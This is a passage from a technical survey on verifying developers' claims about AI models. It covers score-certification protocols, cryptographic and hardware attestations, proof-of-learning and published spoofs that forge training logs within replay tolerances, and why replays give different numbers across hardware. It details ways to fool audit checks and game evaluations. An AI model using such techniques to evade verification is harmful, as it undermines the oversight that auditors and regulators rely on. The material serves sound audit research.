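In the interactive version, the prover first sends only the total number of right answers. The verifier can check this total by repeated halving. It secretly picks one task from the sample. The prover then states a total for each half of the sample, and the verifier checks that the two add up to the claimed total and names the half that contains its task. They repeat this with the named half until only one task and its claimed mark remain. The verifier then evaluates that task to check the mark.

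If the total is 100 too high, the totals for the two halves must together be 100 too high. Averaged over the verifier's random choices, the excess per task stays at 4% after each split, so the last mark is false with probability at least 4%, unless the prover's totals fail to add up before then. The verifier repeats the procedure about 1/g times.

Halving reduces what the prover sends from on the order of 1/g² bits to on the order of 1/g, times logarithmic factors. At g = 0.02 those factors cancel the reduction, because 50 rounds of halving take about 3,400 bits and the full list of marks takes 2,500. At g = 0.001 the list takes a million bits, and halving takes about a fifth of that. Couteau and colleagues call the saving modest, and it hardly matters if the verifier has to send the tasks, which are much larger.

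### Who has to draw the tasks

The verifier evaluates only 50 tasks but still has to draw all 2,500. Couteau and colleagues prove that when tasks come from a real population, no amount of interaction reduces the number of draws below the order of 1/g². If a model always gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, for example, its score equals the share of easy questions in the population. The verifier can learn that share only by sampling, because a prover can behave exactly as it would if easy questions were more common.

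The bound applies to scores well away from 0% and 100%. If the claim is that a model never gives harmful answers, the verifier can evaluate 150 random cases by itself and reject the claim if any answer is harmful. This catches a harm rate above 2% with probability 95%.

Drawing tasks often takes much less work than evaluating them, as when a company can record users' questions but needs experts to judge the replies. Where it doesn't, the verifier can avoid the bound by using a program that generates tasks from random seeds. The same seed always gives the same task, so the verifier can specify 2,500 tasks by sending two random numbers, a and b. Both sides then compute seed number j as aj + b in a finite number system. Any two of these seeds are independent, which is enough to keep the sample's average close to the true score. The prover generates and evaluates all 2,500 tasks, and the verifier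 generates only the 50 it rechecks.

The seeds could also come from a public lottery held after the prover has fixed the model. The prover would then evaluate the sample once, and any number of auditors could recheck about 1/g tasks each. Each auditor would still have to make a new, secret choice of tasks. Using one sample for k different measures increases its size only in proportion to log k.

### When the two sides mark differently

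Human graders often disagree about the same answer, so a verifier that rejected at the first difference would reject honest provers. Couteau and colleagues suppose that the two sides' marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, can differ by any amount on a share ρ of tasks and by at most γ on the rest. The mean mismatch is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

The verifier now measures how much its marks differ from the prover's on the rechecked tasks, and accepts if the average difference is at most g/2. This difference is about κ or less for an honest prover. It is at least about g − κ for a prover whose claim is too far from the truth, because the verifier's graders may be biased towards the false claim by κ. This leaves a gap of about g − 2κ for telling the two cases apart.

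With g = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, an honest prover shows a difference of at most 1% and a dishonest one at least 4%, so a threshold of 2.5% separates them. The usable gap is 0.03, so, ignoring constants, the prover needs 1/0.03² ≈ 1,100 evaluations and the verifier needs 0.05/0.03² ≈ 56. If the graders always agreed, the prover would need 400 and the verifier 20.

With g = 0.05 and κ = 0.03, the usable gap is −0.01 and the check fails, because an honest prover's marks may differ from the verifier's by 3% and a dishonest prover's by as little as 2%. Suppose the verifier's graders would give the model 85%. The prover's graders might give it 88% or 82%, and a prover whose graders gave 82% can submit the same marks as one whose graders gave 88%. The verifier can't distinguish the two, although the dishonest prover's claim is 6 points too high. Couteau and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong marks,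 no protocol works when g is below 2κ, however many evaluations the parties make.

The protocol certifies the average given by the prover's graders and assumes κ is known. An auditor would have to estimate κ separately, for instance by having both sets of graders mark the same answers. If the two sets disagree more than the auditor assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Proving the score of a secret model

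These protocols require the verifier to query the model. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer instead publishes evidence that anyone can check without access to the weights. A zkSNARK is a short proof that a computation was correct, and it can keep some of the computation's inputs secret. For each test item, the developer publishes the model's output, a hash of the weights, and a proof that weights with this hash produce this output. South and colleagues call this bundle a verifiable evaluation attestation. A customer checks the proofs and works out the score. With a further proof, the developer can publish the score without the individual outputs.

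Proving takes far longer than checking. South and colleagues report these costs for a single output:

| Model | Weights | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 kB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 kB |
| Image decoder | 1.1 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 46 min | 2.7 s | 0.7 MB |

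For a language model, one output is one token. Constructing the proofs for a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take nanoGPT's developer about a month on one machine and require a 219-gigabyte file.

Newer systems handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B. Proving one run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a model the provider has committed to. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it processes about 110 tokens per second for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 chip. At that speed, proofs for 2,500 test questions of 1,000 tokens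 each would take a little over six hours.

This is still 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model without a proof, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Long agent tasks would probably cost more per token. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, notes that FlashProve works with contexts of 1,024 tokens, where attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, is a small share of the work.

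Another type of attestation covers a model's loss instead of its test answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that committed weights reach a stated loss on public text. For 512 tokens, proving took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, not counting the time to commit to the weights.

Many of these proofs cover a slightly altered model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that the usual proof systems need exact arithmetic, so developers convert the model's weights and calculations to fixed-point numbers. The researchers consider the resulting difference acceptable for running a model but not for verifying its training.

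Sampling can reduce the computation needed for proofs here too. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the prover commit to all the intermediate values of a run in a Merkle tree and open only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12, but the verifier only spot-checks the run instead of getting a proof of all of it, and the method reveals some of the weights.

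Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues use trusted hardware instead in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The developer loads encrypted weights into a sealed area of a processor, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The processor runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and test to the score. Neither side sees the other's secrets, but both must trust the hardware's manufacturer. In a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar unsealed processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The model also had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51% on a multiple-choice test, while the uncompressed version scored 59%. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with sealed memory could reduce the overhead to about five times.

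### What a verified score leaves open

A developer can produce a valid proof of a 97% score on a public benchmark even if it trained the model on the benchmark's questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows that a developer who fits a model to the audit data can get a certificate for accuracy that the model does not have on other data. Couteau and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the verifier collects its tasks after the developer has fixed the model. Schnabl and colleagues keep the test secret, which works only as long as nobody leaks it. If a benchmark is already public, an auditor has to look for traces of its questions in the model, using the data tests covered later.

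The developer may also submit one model for the audit and serve customers a cheaper one. South and colleagues propose that customers challenge the developer to prove that a reply came from weights with the audited hash. If the developer uses a substitute for 10% of requests, there is a 96% chance that 30 random challenges will include at least one of the substitute's replies. The developer will fail that challenge if the audited model would have answered differently. With FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in a thousand would add 7–10% to the developer's computing costs. Each update to the weights changes the hash, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation.

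Finally, the test may not resemble the model's actual use. A developer who knows how a task generator works can train on other tasks from it, and the resulting score will be accurate for that generator but poor evidence about anything else. Even when generated tasks closely resemble real ones, scores for small groups can be misleading. Let τ be the largest difference in any event's probability between the generated and real data. Couteau and colleagues show that a certified overall score can be off by up to τ for the real population. For a group that makes up a share β of the generated data, the error can reach 2τ/(β − τ). If τ is 0.01 and the group makes up 5% of the generated data, its true score could differ from the certified one by 50 percentage points.

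## Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

A verified test score doesn't show how the developer trained the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed recording this in a log of checkpoints and data order, which a verifier can check by replaying selected steps.

Proof-of-learning was designed mainly to catch model thieves. If a company's model leaked and someone else claimed to have trained it, a court could ask both sides for a training log, and only the company should be able to produce one. The scheme was also meant for companies that spread training across machines they do not control. A regulator, however, has to catch a developer who did train the model but misdescribes how. Such a developer may be willing to spend more on a false log than a thief, who needs one that is cheap to make.

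### What the prover logs

Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two image-recognition networks. They trained ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in a hundred classes. Each network trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. An epoch took 390 steps with batches of 128 images, so a full run had 78,000 steps.

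During training, the prover logs:

- the weights, as a checkpoint every k steps
- the data order, meaning which examples went into each batch
- a hash of each batch, as a commitment to the data
- the settings, such as the architecture, loss, optimizer and learning rate.

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and timestamps it or publishes it in a public ledger. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot then claim to have published it first. If the data is confidential, the prover can publish only the hashes and hand over batches when the verifier asks for them.

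### How the verifier checks the log

1. The verifier tests whether the starting weights are random. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical check, compares the values in each layer with the distribution that the prover says it drew them from.
2. It measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which is the size of that update.
3. In each epoch, it picks the Q largest updates.
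4. For each of these, it checks the data against the hashes, loads the checkpoint before the update, and runs k steps on the logged batches with the logged settings.
5. It compares the resulting weights W′ with the logged weights W, and rejects the log unless

d(W, W′) ≤ δ

Here d is a measure of distance, such as ordinary straight-line distance with one dimension per weight, and δ is the tolerance.

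Without the first step, a thief could train the stolen model a little further, log that training honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were the random starting weights. The test is sensitive enough to prevent this. ResNet-20's weights failed it after seven training steps on average, when the network's accuracy was 10.5%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing. ResNet-50's weights failed after one step.

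Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. They then also have to supply a log for that model and for any model it came from. Errors build up along such a chain. If a verifier accepts an honest log 95% of the time, it accepts an honest chain of five logs only 77% of the time.

### Setting the tolerance

To allow for hardware noise, δ has to exceed the largest error that an honest replay produces. It also has to be well below the distance between two unrelated models, or the test would accept almost anything. Jia and colleagues estimate that distance by training the same network twice on the same data, with different starting weights and a different batch order. The result is the reference distance, and the tolerance has to satisfy

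largest honest replay error < δ < reference distance

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the reference distance is 71.4. Replaying one step at a time gives errors of about 0.1% of that distance. Replaying all 78,000 steps in one run, with the same starting weights and batches, produces a model 95.5% of the reference distance from the original. The verifier replays short segments because a full replay ends up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model.

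Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the error for the full run to 57%, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help ResNet-50. Saving a checkpoint once an epoch gave smaller errors than that without changing the training.

The right δ depends on the hardware, the model, the data and k, so the verifier has to calibrate it beforehand. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few updates as a rule of thumb. This is generous, because if the log lists a step that left the weights unchanged, a replay that moves them by one ordinary update will differ from the logged result by only about δ.

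### What verification costs

Replaying Q updates of k steps in each of E epochs takes E × Q × k training steps. The table shows this number for the 78,000-step runs with Q = 1. Its last column gives the share of the training data that the verifier can expect to see, calculated with a formula from Jia and colleagues.

| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints stored | Steps replayed | Share of the run | Training data seen |
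|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.3% | 40% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 2,000 | 2.6% | 99% |
| 100 | 780 | 20,000 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 78,000 | 100% | 100% |

Many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, and Jia and colleagues point out that the log then needs no extra storage for weights. But with checkpoints that far apart, the verifier saves no computation, because replaying one update per epoch means replaying the whole run. A smaller k reduces the verifier's computation but requires more storage. For a run like Meta's, k = 10 would require about 90 petabytes for the weights alone.

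The Q-largest rule also needs adapting for language models, which go through most of their training data about once. The verifier would have to take the largest updates from each block of, say, a thousand steps rather than from each pass through the data.

### Why the largest updates

Updates in honest training tend to be small, since a large step can overshoot. Jia and colleagues expected fakes to contain large jumps. In one simple spoof, for example, a thief trains the stolen model for one more epoch, trains a second network from random weights for a short time, and joins the two logs. Every step in the joined log is genuine except the jump from the second network's weights to the stolen model's.

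This jump is about as long as the reference distance and far larger than any honest update, so a verifier that replays the largest update in each epoch is certain to find it. If the verifier instead replayed one random step in each epoch, it would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

The scheme is supposed to show both that the logged steps are valid, meaning that training on the stated data with the stated settings produces them, and that the prover spent the effort of training. The second claim holds only if a spoof takes at least as much computation as an honest run. Jia and colleagues supported this with experiments but could not prove it. They tried running gradient descent backwards from the final weights, which took at least ten times as much computation as training and led to starting weights that failed the randomness test. They conjectured that this kind of reversal never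 takes less computation than training.

Within months, other researchers published a cheaper spoof. The scheme's seven authors then joined Congyu Fang in a critique of their own work. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, trace its weaknesses to three assumptions that nobody has proved for deep networks:

- Reproducibility: honest replay errors stay below a known limit, and the verifier can set δ close to it.
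- Representativeness: if the replayed updates are valid, so are all the others.
- Cheapness: knowing the final weights does not make it cheaper to construct a valid history that leads to them.

Attackers have exploited loose tolerances and the Q-largest rule in practice. The cheapness assumption remains a theoretical gap.

### Spoofs that hide inside the tolerance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, considered a thief who has the final weights and the training data but no log. Their spoof is a series of checkpoints, each less than δ from the next. The replay then only has to stay near the checkpoint it started from, which happens if the gradients are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues make the gradients this small by altering the training images in ways invisible to the eye, using the same methods that attackers use to make a network misclassify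 a picture.

They also exploit the check on the starting weights, a statistical test that ignores where values occur within a layer. A thief can draw values that pass the test and arrange them to resemble the stolen model, so the false log has to cover less distance between the starting weights and the final ones. A prover who had to fix the random seed in advance, as in a protocol described later, could not arrange the values this way.

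Zhang and colleagues count about 31 gradient computations for each false step and one for an honest step, so the spoof takes less computation than training only because it has fewer steps. The table shows how many steps the spoof could have and still both pass and take less time than honest training. With too few steps, its replay errors were larger than an honest log's, and with too many, it took longer to make than the real run.

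| Network and data | Steps in the honest run | Spoof, altering one batch at a time | Spoof, altering all batches in a segment together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

The spoofs succeeded even when the thief used the weakest of four types of graphics processor and the honest developer used the strongest. They also worked when the thief had only the half of CIFAR-10 that the developer had not used, so a verifier could not expose the fraud by comparing the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that requiring a minimum number of steps would not help. This holds for the ImageNet experiment, but on CIFAR-10 the longest successful spoof had only a thirteenth as many steps as the honest run. A developer who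 wants to report less compute than it used could also benefit from a short false history.

In a bolder version of the attack, which failed, the thief trains honestly for a while and then uses one doctored batch to jump to the stolen weights. With about as much computing time as an honest CIFAR-10 run, the attack produced a replay error of 28% of the reference distance, compared with 3% for the honest log. Fang and colleagues could not get this version to work either. They explain that an image contains only 3,072 numbers, each limited to 256 values, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 components, so the attacker can produce few of the possible updates.

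Fang and colleagues replied that the other spoofs depend on the value of k, which the verifier should choose, not the prover. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments used k = 100 and a tolerance of 10% of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues made both values ten times smaller, the method no longer found suitable images. Gradients rarely vanish completely, partly because networks add small constants to their calculations for numerical stability, and a tight tolerance makes the remaining gradient detectable.

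The same paper presents a simpler spoof that defeats this defence for any k. The thief declares a tiny learning rate instead of shrinking the gradients, so the weights hardly change during the replay, whatever the data is. The thief creates the checkpoints by interpolating between random starting weights and the stolen weights.

Fang and colleagues call this the infinitesimal update attack. It takes at most one forward pass of compute per logged segment, while honest training takes about three per step, or 300 for a segment of 100 steps. Fang and colleagues calculate that Zhang and colleagues' batch-by-batch method would need about 43,000 for the same segment, assuming ten rounds of alteration per batch. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the verifier replayed every update with a tolerance of 0.8% of the reference distance, and the spoof passed with errors far below that limit. Reducing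 the tolerance δ further would cause honest logs to start failing without stopping the thief, who can always interpolate more finely.

The data in such a log can be random. This matters more to a regulator than to a court deciding whether a model was stolen, because a developer could list only licensed books as training data and the log would pass the replay no matter how the developer had trained the model.

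### Why a better tolerance is hard to find

The infinitesimal spoof works because the tolerance is the same for every step. Jia and colleagues assumed that the noise follows the same distribution throughout training. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors from replaying honest training are usually larger early in training than later, so a single tolerance that accepts the early steps is too loose for the later ones.

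Fang and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a given share of honest replays, say 99%. For any kind of attacker, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted fakes below a chosen limit. If the smallest tolerance for honest replays exceeds the largest one for fakes, no tolerance meets both requirements. Nobody can calculate these values in general, because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software.

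As an improvement, they propose judging the error relative to how far the weights moved. Suppose an honest update has length 1 and noise shifts the replay by 0.005. In a spoof, the log might show a move of 0.005 while the replay hardly moves. The discrepancy is 0.005 in both cases, so a fixed tolerance of 0.008 accepts both. The new rule compares the discrepancy with the shorter of the logged and replayed moves. The discrepancy is half a percent of that length in the honest case, but many times that length in the spoof.

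With this rule, the verifier rejected both the infinitesimal spoof and Zhang and colleagues' spoofs. In all five runs, it still accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than usual. The paper stresses that the rule may not be the best possible and that spoofs designed to beat it may exist. *OVIG* (2026), a later replay system, lists several reasons why honest replays differ, including different chips and low-level software. How tight a tolerance can be in practice depends on these details, which the next section examines.

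### Spoofs that steer the verifier

Jia and colleagues themselves noticed a weakness in the Q-largest rule. A prover who knows Q can make Q genuine updates in each epoch with a very large learning rate, and the verifier will replay only those. They suggested using a larger Q, also replaying some random updates, or testing the model's accuracy at intervals, since the oversized updates would probably reduce it.

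Fang and colleagues built this spoof and called it blindfold top-Q. With Q = 5, the thief computed five valid, oversized updates per epoch and filled the rest of the epoch with interpolated checkpoints. The verifier picked the five valid updates every time, so it missed all the invalid ones. If the log has a checkpoint for every step, the thief computes 5 real steps per epoch instead of 390, or 1.3% of the original training, plus the interpolation.

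To rule out such spoofs, the verifier would need a representative subset, which Fang and colleagues define as a set of updates that contains an invalid one whenever the log does. The full log qualifies, but replaying it saves no compute. They argue that a smaller set would have to depend on how updates relate to each other, whereas the Q-largest rule considers the size of each update separately. Finding such a set would require knowing which updates were necessary to a model's training, which optimizer researchers have not worked out.

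Random selection has the opposite weakness. It would almost certainly miss the single jump in two joined logs, but in the blindfold spoof 385 of every 390 steps are false, so replaying one step at random has a 99% chance of checking a false one. A verifier can combine the two rules, as Jia and colleagues suggested, but the combination isn't guaranteed to detect spoofs that neither rule was designed to catch.

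Later systems have mostly moved away from selection rules that the prover can predict. In *SciCheck* (2026), the prover commits to each epoch's checkpoints in a Merkle tree before a public source of randomness, such as the next block of a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will replay. *SciCheck* also measures the replay error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also uses random replay and combines it with a signed record of the run. A later section covers such records.

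Researchers still treat large updates as a warning sign. Choi and colleagues' tests include a plot of each segment's weight change. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses signals logged during training to decide where to sample. It credits proof-of-learning as the precedent but cites Fang and colleagues' critique as a reason to be cautious about what a successful replay shows.

### Does knowing the final weights help?

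Even if the verifier replayed every step with a perfect tolerance, a thief could in principle still pass by finding a shortcut to a sequence of genuine gradient steps that ends at the stolen weights. Every step would be valid, so no replay could expose the theft, and the log would not establish precedence, meaning who trained the model first.

For some simple models this is easy. If the loss has a single lowest point, anyone who trains for long enough on the same data ends up with the same weights and a genuine log. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and many paths lead to each of them. Unlike an honest developer, the thief knows in advance which low point the path must reach. It is an open problem whether knowing this reduces the computation needed to construct a path.

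Fang and colleagues derive some properties that a shortcut would need to have. Honest runs vary in how much compute they use, so a thief could train repeatedly and hope for a run that uses unusually little. If compute typically varies by 5% around its average, the thief would need at least about 110 complete runs for a two-in-three chance of a history that took half the average compute. The researchers also show that a reliable shortcut would tend to produce histories from a small part of the range that honest training covers, which a verifier might be able to notice, but neither result rules out a clever shortcut.

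The authors also tried to construct such histories on the CIFAR networks, and none of their attempts succeeded:

- Independent training: models trained with different starting weights and data order ended up 71.5 apart for ResNet-20, although the weights themselves had a length of only 55.5. A thief will not arrive at the stolen weights by chance.
- Reordering the data: they took single training steps on each image in turn, and no image moved the thief's model closer to the stolen one. The gradient of a batch is the average of its images' gradients, so a different order is unlikely to help.
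- Synthetic data: they generated images designed to pull the model towards the stolen weights. Progress towards those weights tended to worsen the training loss, and the reverse.
- A rigged optimizer: they let the thief combine past updates in whatever proportions came closest to the target. The distance shrank steadily but was still large after as much computation as honest training.

Fang and colleagues infer from these failures that no such shortcut currently exists for deep networks, though they acknowledge that advances in learning theory could produce one. They recommend timestamps and commitments to the data as a practical safeguard. If the rightful owner has already published a signed log, a later claim to the same weights fails no matter how good its log is.

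This is reassuring about thieves but much less so about developers. Fang and colleagues attribute the attacks' failures to the thief not having the starting weights, the order of the data and the rest of the real log. A dishonest developer has all of these and can leave most of the log genuine, changing only the parts it wants to hide. A timestamp doesn't settle anything either when there is only one claimant. Even a proof that a false history takes as much compute as a real run would not rule out forgery, because a developer with enough at stake might accept that.

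### Choosing between rival owners

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) return to the court dispute over who owns a model. They use "proof-of-training" for any scheme that settles ownership by examining training records, including proof-of-learning. They argue that researchers had been fixing one attack at a time, and they try instead to classify all the attacks that are both affordable and hard to detect with existing methods.

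Their thief has the model, all the training data and full knowledge of the training procedure, even the random seed. A forged record can contain a manipulated training algorithm or fabricated data. The thief can also work forwards, by running a rigged procedure from the start, or backwards, by inventing the checkpoints and then looking for something to justify them. Chang and colleagues test four attacks:

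- Pulled training: the thief trains normally but adds a term to the loss that draws the weights towards the stolen model, so training finishes sooner.
- Infinitesimal updates, as in Fang and colleagues.
- Interpolation: the thief invents checkpoints between random weights and the stolen ones and offers no data to back them up.
- Reversed training: the thief starts from the stolen weights, trains on wrongly labelled data with a pull towards random weights, and then reverses the order of the checkpoints.

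Jia and colleagues dismissed pulled training because the verifier would see the stolen weights in the loss function. Chang and colleagues reply that provers may submit their training code as an executable program, which is hard to inspect. A verifier who accepts only readable code and standard algorithms could block this attack, but would have to reimplement every algorithm that provers submit.

Chang and colleagues use reversed training to break a scheme that Yunpeng Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023. To keep the data private, Liu's verifier sees only the checkpoints and compares six statistical properties. The scheme assumed that thieves have little data and that developers save a checkpoint every epoch. In their attack, Chang and colleagues gave the thief all of CIFAR-10 and saved a checkpoint every five epochs. Five of the six properties were then identical for the honest and forged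 records. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, is supposed to be smaller in an honest record, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forgery.

Their own scheme also works without the training data. It relies on the idea that an honest sequence of checkpoints carries information about the data that produced it, while a forged one carries less, because the stolen weights did part of the work. The verifier proceeds as follows:

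1. It checks the format of each claimant's record and tests whether the starting weights are random.
2. It searches for a small set of synthetic images such that training on them moves the model from one logged checkpoint to a later one. The method, trajectory matching, comes from research on compressing datasets.
3. It trains three new networks on the synthetic images and measures their average accuracy on test images of its own.
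4. It awards the model to the claimant whose record leads to the highest accuracy.

If the record is honest, the synthetic images should capture some of what the real ones taught the model. The table shows the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the most successful forgery, for different numbers of synthetic images. A ratio below 1 means that a thief's forgery beat the honest record. A dash means that Chang and colleagues give no result.

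| Network and data | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

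With the most synthetic images, the honest owner won in all six cases, but a thief won in 6 of the 16 settings overall. Some winning margins are also small for deciding who owns a valuable model. (For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the paper's breakdown by attack gives a worst case of 1.16 with the most images, not 1.30.) Pulled training was usually the hardest attack to beat, since it is the closest to real training. Against interpolation, the ratio reached 10.8. The margins tended to grow with larger networks and harder data. The paper presents this as a good sign for commercial models, although ResNet-34 is tiny compared with them.

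The scheme's theory assumes that a thief cannot find a way to train with less computation than honest developers use, except by using the stolen weights, since honest developers would otherwise adopt it too. It also assumes that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than running the training step. Both assumptions are plausible, but they cover much of what Fang and colleagues left as an open problem. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks a strict security proof and that they have not applied it to large language models, whose size would make the search for synthetic data computationally demanding. In addition, most trajectory-matching methods are designed for images.

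The scheme can only rank competing claims. If the real owner doesn't come forward, the best forgery wins, and a regulator with a single developer's log has nothing to rank it against. Refereed learning has a similar limit, since it needs at least one honest prover. A dispute over a stolen model usually includes an honest party with its own log, but when a developer misreports its own training run, nobody else has a record of it.

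## Replaying training when hardware gives different numbers

An honest replay of training steps often does not reproduce the recorded weights exactly, so a verifier needs to allow some tolerance. The spoofs of proof-of-learning that take the least compute stay within that tolerance. Some researchers have tried to make replays match bit for bit. Others accept that machines differ and measure the difference, or add statistical checks to a few replayed segments.

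### Why honest replays differ

Computers do most of the arithmetic of training in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Around 10⁸, neighbouring values are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of its terms:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

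The discrepancy is usually much smaller. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which adding 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders produces results that differ by the smallest amount that 32 bits can express.

Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product can be a sum of thousands of terms, and the gradient for one weight is a sum over every token in the batch. A graphics processor divides these sums among thousands of threads in a way that depends on its number of computing units and the size of its caches, so two types of chip will add the same terms in different orders. In some kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation, each group of threads adds its share as soon as it finishes. The order then depends on timing, so one chip can give two different answers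 to the same calculation.

How a developer spreads the work over many chips also matters. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes models trained under two settings of a software library that differ only in the order and grouping of the gradient sums. In a 50-step trial on eight chips, one setting ran three times as fast as the other. Developers therefore have good reason to choose the layout that suits their own cluster, and an auditor with a smaller cluster may be unable to copy that layout.

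Small differences grow because each step starts from the result of the last. Take two copies of a single weight that differ by a tiny amount d. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, they differ by about

d' = (1 − ηc)d

where c is the curvature of the loss at that point. In the bottom of a bowl c is positive and the copies move together, provided η is not too large. On the top of a ridge c is negative and they move apart. If ηc stayed at −0.01, a difference of one part in ten million would grow to the size of the weight itself in about 1,600 steps.

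Summers and Dinneen tested this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) by changing only the last bit of one weight in a network's first layer. After one pass through the data, the accuracies of the changed and unchanged networks differed by 0.18 percentage points, and by the end of training the networks were substantially different. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found that tiny changes reliably make runs diverge if they occur during an early, chaotic phase of training, but that this effect quickly weakens for changes made after that phase.

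The differences can affect behaviour that a regulator cares about. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning under six hardware and software configurations that differed in their floating-point arithmetic. The share of failures that the model disclosed ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of tasks it solved ranged only from 33% to 46%. A developer could therefore run one declared recipe on several configurations, keep the model it liked best, and still describe the training truthfully. But when the researchers repeated a single configuration five times, they got identical bits each time.

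### Identical bits on one type of chip

So one solution is to fix the configuration and record it. Reproducing the outputs of a finished model may require little more than good records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs whenever the chip model, software versions, number format and way of splitting the model across chips stayed the same, unless a kernel added terms in the order they arrived. Training is harder because many groups of threads contribute to each gradient in the backward pass, and making them add their contributions in a fixed order takes time.

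Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this cost for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips:

| Tokens per sequence | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 532 ms | 540 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999 ms | 1,038 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,130 ms | 1,222 ms | 8.2% |

On a $100 million training run, that would come to between $1.6 million and $8.2 million. Most of the slowdown comes from attention, whose share of the work grows with sequence length. According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, can cut the throughput of the backward pass by 37.9%. Better scheduling of the additions made that pass up to 1.28 times faster.

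*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the waiting. Before adding, the program calculates an upper limit on the total and uses it to choose a small unit. Each group of threads rounds its contribution to a whole number of units, and whole numbers give the same sum in any order. On an H100, the backward pass was 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel, so determinism may no longer slow down this part of training.

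The slowdown could be larger for other parallel layouts. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer and must add up their partial results each time they run it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the usual fast method is not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes, and that the deterministic alternatives lose 64% or 89% of the bandwidth. They estimate that the faster alternative could add 6–10% to the time per step, although the effect may be small if the chips can calculate and communicate at the same time. They propose a special kernel to remove this slowdown but have not built it.

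Some developers want determinism for their own purposes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic kernels that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for pre-training, post-training and running its models, with minimal loss of speed. The company uses them to find hardware and software faults.

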